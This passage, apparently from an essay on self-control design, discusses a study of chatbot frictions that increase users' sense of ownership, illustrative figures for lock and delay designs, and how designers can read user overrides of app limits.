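An AI assistant might help a user resist the urge to let it do her thinking. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot that each made it harder to get or use a ready-made answer. They asked 24 people to write paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics, one with each version, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no help. After each paragraph, people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt the writing was their own. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.00.

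| What the chatbot required | Increase in the rating |
|---|---|
| It replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| The user had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| It replied with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| The reply was visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| The user had to draft an answer before seeing the reply | 1.04 |
| The reply was visible only while the user held down four keys | 1.00 |

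People who wrote without help gave ratings 2.71 points higher than with the ordinary chatbot. They also finished sooner, on average, than with any of the six versions. So the constraints gave people more of a sense that the work was theirs, but removed the time saving that makes a chatbot attractive. Some constraints also helped people remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with the one that asked questions, and 0.88 when people wrote alone.

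Whether a constraint helped depended on what the person wanted to do. One participant found the chatbot's questions "pretty helpful" for thinking a subject through. Another had already decided what to argue and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", so the questions got in the way. A third thought questions would be useful for studying but wanted them optional for writing. When asked to design their own chatbot, many participants described one that could switch between asking questions and helping directly.

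Others dodged the constraints. One participant reached the 20-word minimum by padding his prompts with repeated letters, and another by pasting in text the chatbot had written earlier. Like the drivers who hooked their belts to the door handle, they met the requirement without doing what the designers had hoped for. When the reply kept vanishing after 15 seconds, at least one person gave up on it and wrote the paragraph himself. That would please a designer who wants people to rely less on AI, but not one who wants them to understand its replies.

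The participants hadn't asked for these constraints, and the paragraphs were short exercises they had little reason to care about. The study therefore can't show whether someone who wants to think for herself would leave a constraint on once the work became tedious. OpenAI has offered an optional constraint since July 2025, ChatGPT's "study mode", which takes users through a problem step by step. Chen and Gero suggest observing, over days or weeks, when and why people turn such features on.

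### Four ways out

The formula can also cover one-tap dismissal and a lock with an exception for emergencies, if the designer guesses s and h for each. The figures for these two designs are invented, like those for the delay and the plain lock:

| Design | Impulses resisted (s) | Harm to a misjudged user (h) | Net value if the designer is right 90% of the time | If right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
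| One-tap dismissal | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ten-second delay | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Day's lock with an emergency exception | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Day's lock | 0.95 | 20 | 2.3 | −2.7 |

One-tap dismissal is the safest choice for a designer who knows almost nothing about the user, but people learn to tap without reading, as they do with cookie banners. Waiting out a delay takes longer to become automatic, and the delay gives the urge a chance to pass. But it also applies to everyone alike, so a man who wants to scroll after his late shift waits ten seconds every night for nothing. He needs a way to turn the delay off for good.

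In this example the lock with an exception does best. The exception lets some people give in to impulses that the plain lock would have stopped, but it removes most of the harm the plain lock causes. This holds only if people use the exception mainly when they need it. If everyone claimed an emergency every night, the lock would be no stricter than one-tap dismissal.

Mercedes-Benz found one way to discourage drivers from routinely overriding its seat-belt interlock. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Dyson, 1973), a letter from the American regulator, describes the interlock's emergency feature. The driver had to get out, open the bonnet, press a knob, close the bonnet and return to his seat. He then had three minutes in which he could start the engine without a belt. Hardly anyone would do this every morning to avoid wearing a belt, but a driver whose interlock had failed could use it to get home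 without having to prove to anybody that he had a good reason.

Requiring effort to override a lock is a poor filter when an emergency leaves no time for it. Someone whose friend is threatening to harm himself shouldn't have to solve ten sums before she can reply. It would be better to decide in advance what the lock never covers. If the phone locked the videos in a social app but left its messages open, she could answer her friend without declaring an emergency. An exception should also last as long as the need for it. The speed limiter could safely come back on when the driver slowed down, but if the phone locked the app again whenever she left it to look up a helpline, she would be shut out of the conversation while her friend still needed help.

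A designer who is worried about abuse would do better to let the user through every time and ask her about it the next day than to ration overrides. A ration of three emergency unlocks a month, for example, would limit abuse, but it would also refuse the user a fourth, however serious the emergency, and she might hesitate to use the third.

Users could also choose for themselves how hard it is to override a limit. In the Digital Addiction experiment, the researchers decided how long people had to wait for more time on an app. A phone's owner might instead choose the delay herself at noon, setting it to ten minutes on weeknights and none on Fridays, with messages always open. The phone could apply a stricter setting immediately and a looser one only from the next day, so that she couldn't undo her plan on impulse at 11 p.m. If she had made a mistake, she would have to keep the setting for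 one evening.

This approach raises p. The designer of a default is guessing what millions of people want, whereas a user who chooses a ten-minute wait has said what she wants. It is reasonable to make an override harder when the user has asked for that, and to keep it easy when she has merely failed to object. But p will still be less than 1. Many of the gym members who took contracts to exercise more ended up worse off, and phone users can also commit to too much. A strict setting should therefore lapse after a month or so unless the user renews it.

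### What an override tells the designer

Suppose a company puts the ten-second delay on 1,000 phones, and 700 of the owners want it because it stops them on 40% of nights. They skip it on the other 60%. The 300 who don't want it skip it on 95% of nights. On a typical night, 420 owners who want the delay and 285 who don't will skip it. About 60% of the people who skip it therefore want it, so one override lowers the chance that a user wants the delay only from 70% to 60%.

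If she puts the phone down instead, the chance that she wants the delay rises to 95%, because 280 of the 700 users who want it will do this, compared with only 15 of the 300 who don't. If she skips the delay seven nights running, the chance falls to 9%, because only about 20 of the 700 will do that, compared with about 210 of the 300.

The calculation assumes that everyone who wants the delay is equally good at resisting, so it doesn't by itself justify removing the delay after seven overrides in a row. Suppose instead that 100 of the 700 users who want the delay can never resist, and the other 600 skip it slightly less often than the calculation assumed, so that the average stays the same. Then about a third of the users who skip it seven nights running still want it, and it has helped them least. Removing the delay would abandon these users, who resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but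 imposing a lock on everyone in this group would be wrong for the other two thirds.

The designer can learn more from when and how people override the delay. Someone who turns it off in the settings at noon probably doesn't want it, but someone who skips it at 11 p.m. and leaves it on for the next night may still want it. The designer can also look at what a user does after skipping it. If she sends three messages and closes the app, the delay was probably in her way. If she watches videos until 1 a.m., she may have given in to an impulse, or she may have the next day off.

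A strict machine gives its designer much less evidence of what users want. If it locks an app for a day, people who want the lock and people who hate it both stay out, so the designer has only their complaints to go on. This is another reason to start with an easy override, such as a delay that users can skip. After a month, the company could offer the lock to people who keep skipping the delay but say they want to stop.

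A low number of overrides is even harder to interpret. The *Nudgeable, to a degree* experiment gave students in university residences a default room temperature. On average they felt neutral or slightly positive about the experiment, but some had kept the default only because they didn't believe they could change it. An engineer who saw that they hadn't touched the thermostat might have assumed they were comfortable. A low number could also be misleading for the interlock, because a driver who had unplugged the sensor never had to override the interlock again.

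A company that judges its designers by how seldom people override the machine gives them a reason to hide the override button. It also repeats the mistake of choosing the default with the fewest opt-outs, which ignores what people who never opt out want. Before the company treats the absence of an override as evidence that a user wants the delay, it should at least check that she knows the delay exists, knows how to turn it off, and has done so once. Even then, she may be keeping it out of habit.

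The company can ask all users whether they want to keep the delay, including those who skip it. The best time to ask is probably the following day, when they aren't watching videos and are less tired. The message could read, "You skipped the wait five times last week. Do you want to keep it, change it or turn it off?" The question should appear rarely, and "turn it off" should be as easy to choose as the other answers. If a user keeps the delay but skips it again that night, the company can offer a longer one, which the user is free to refuse.
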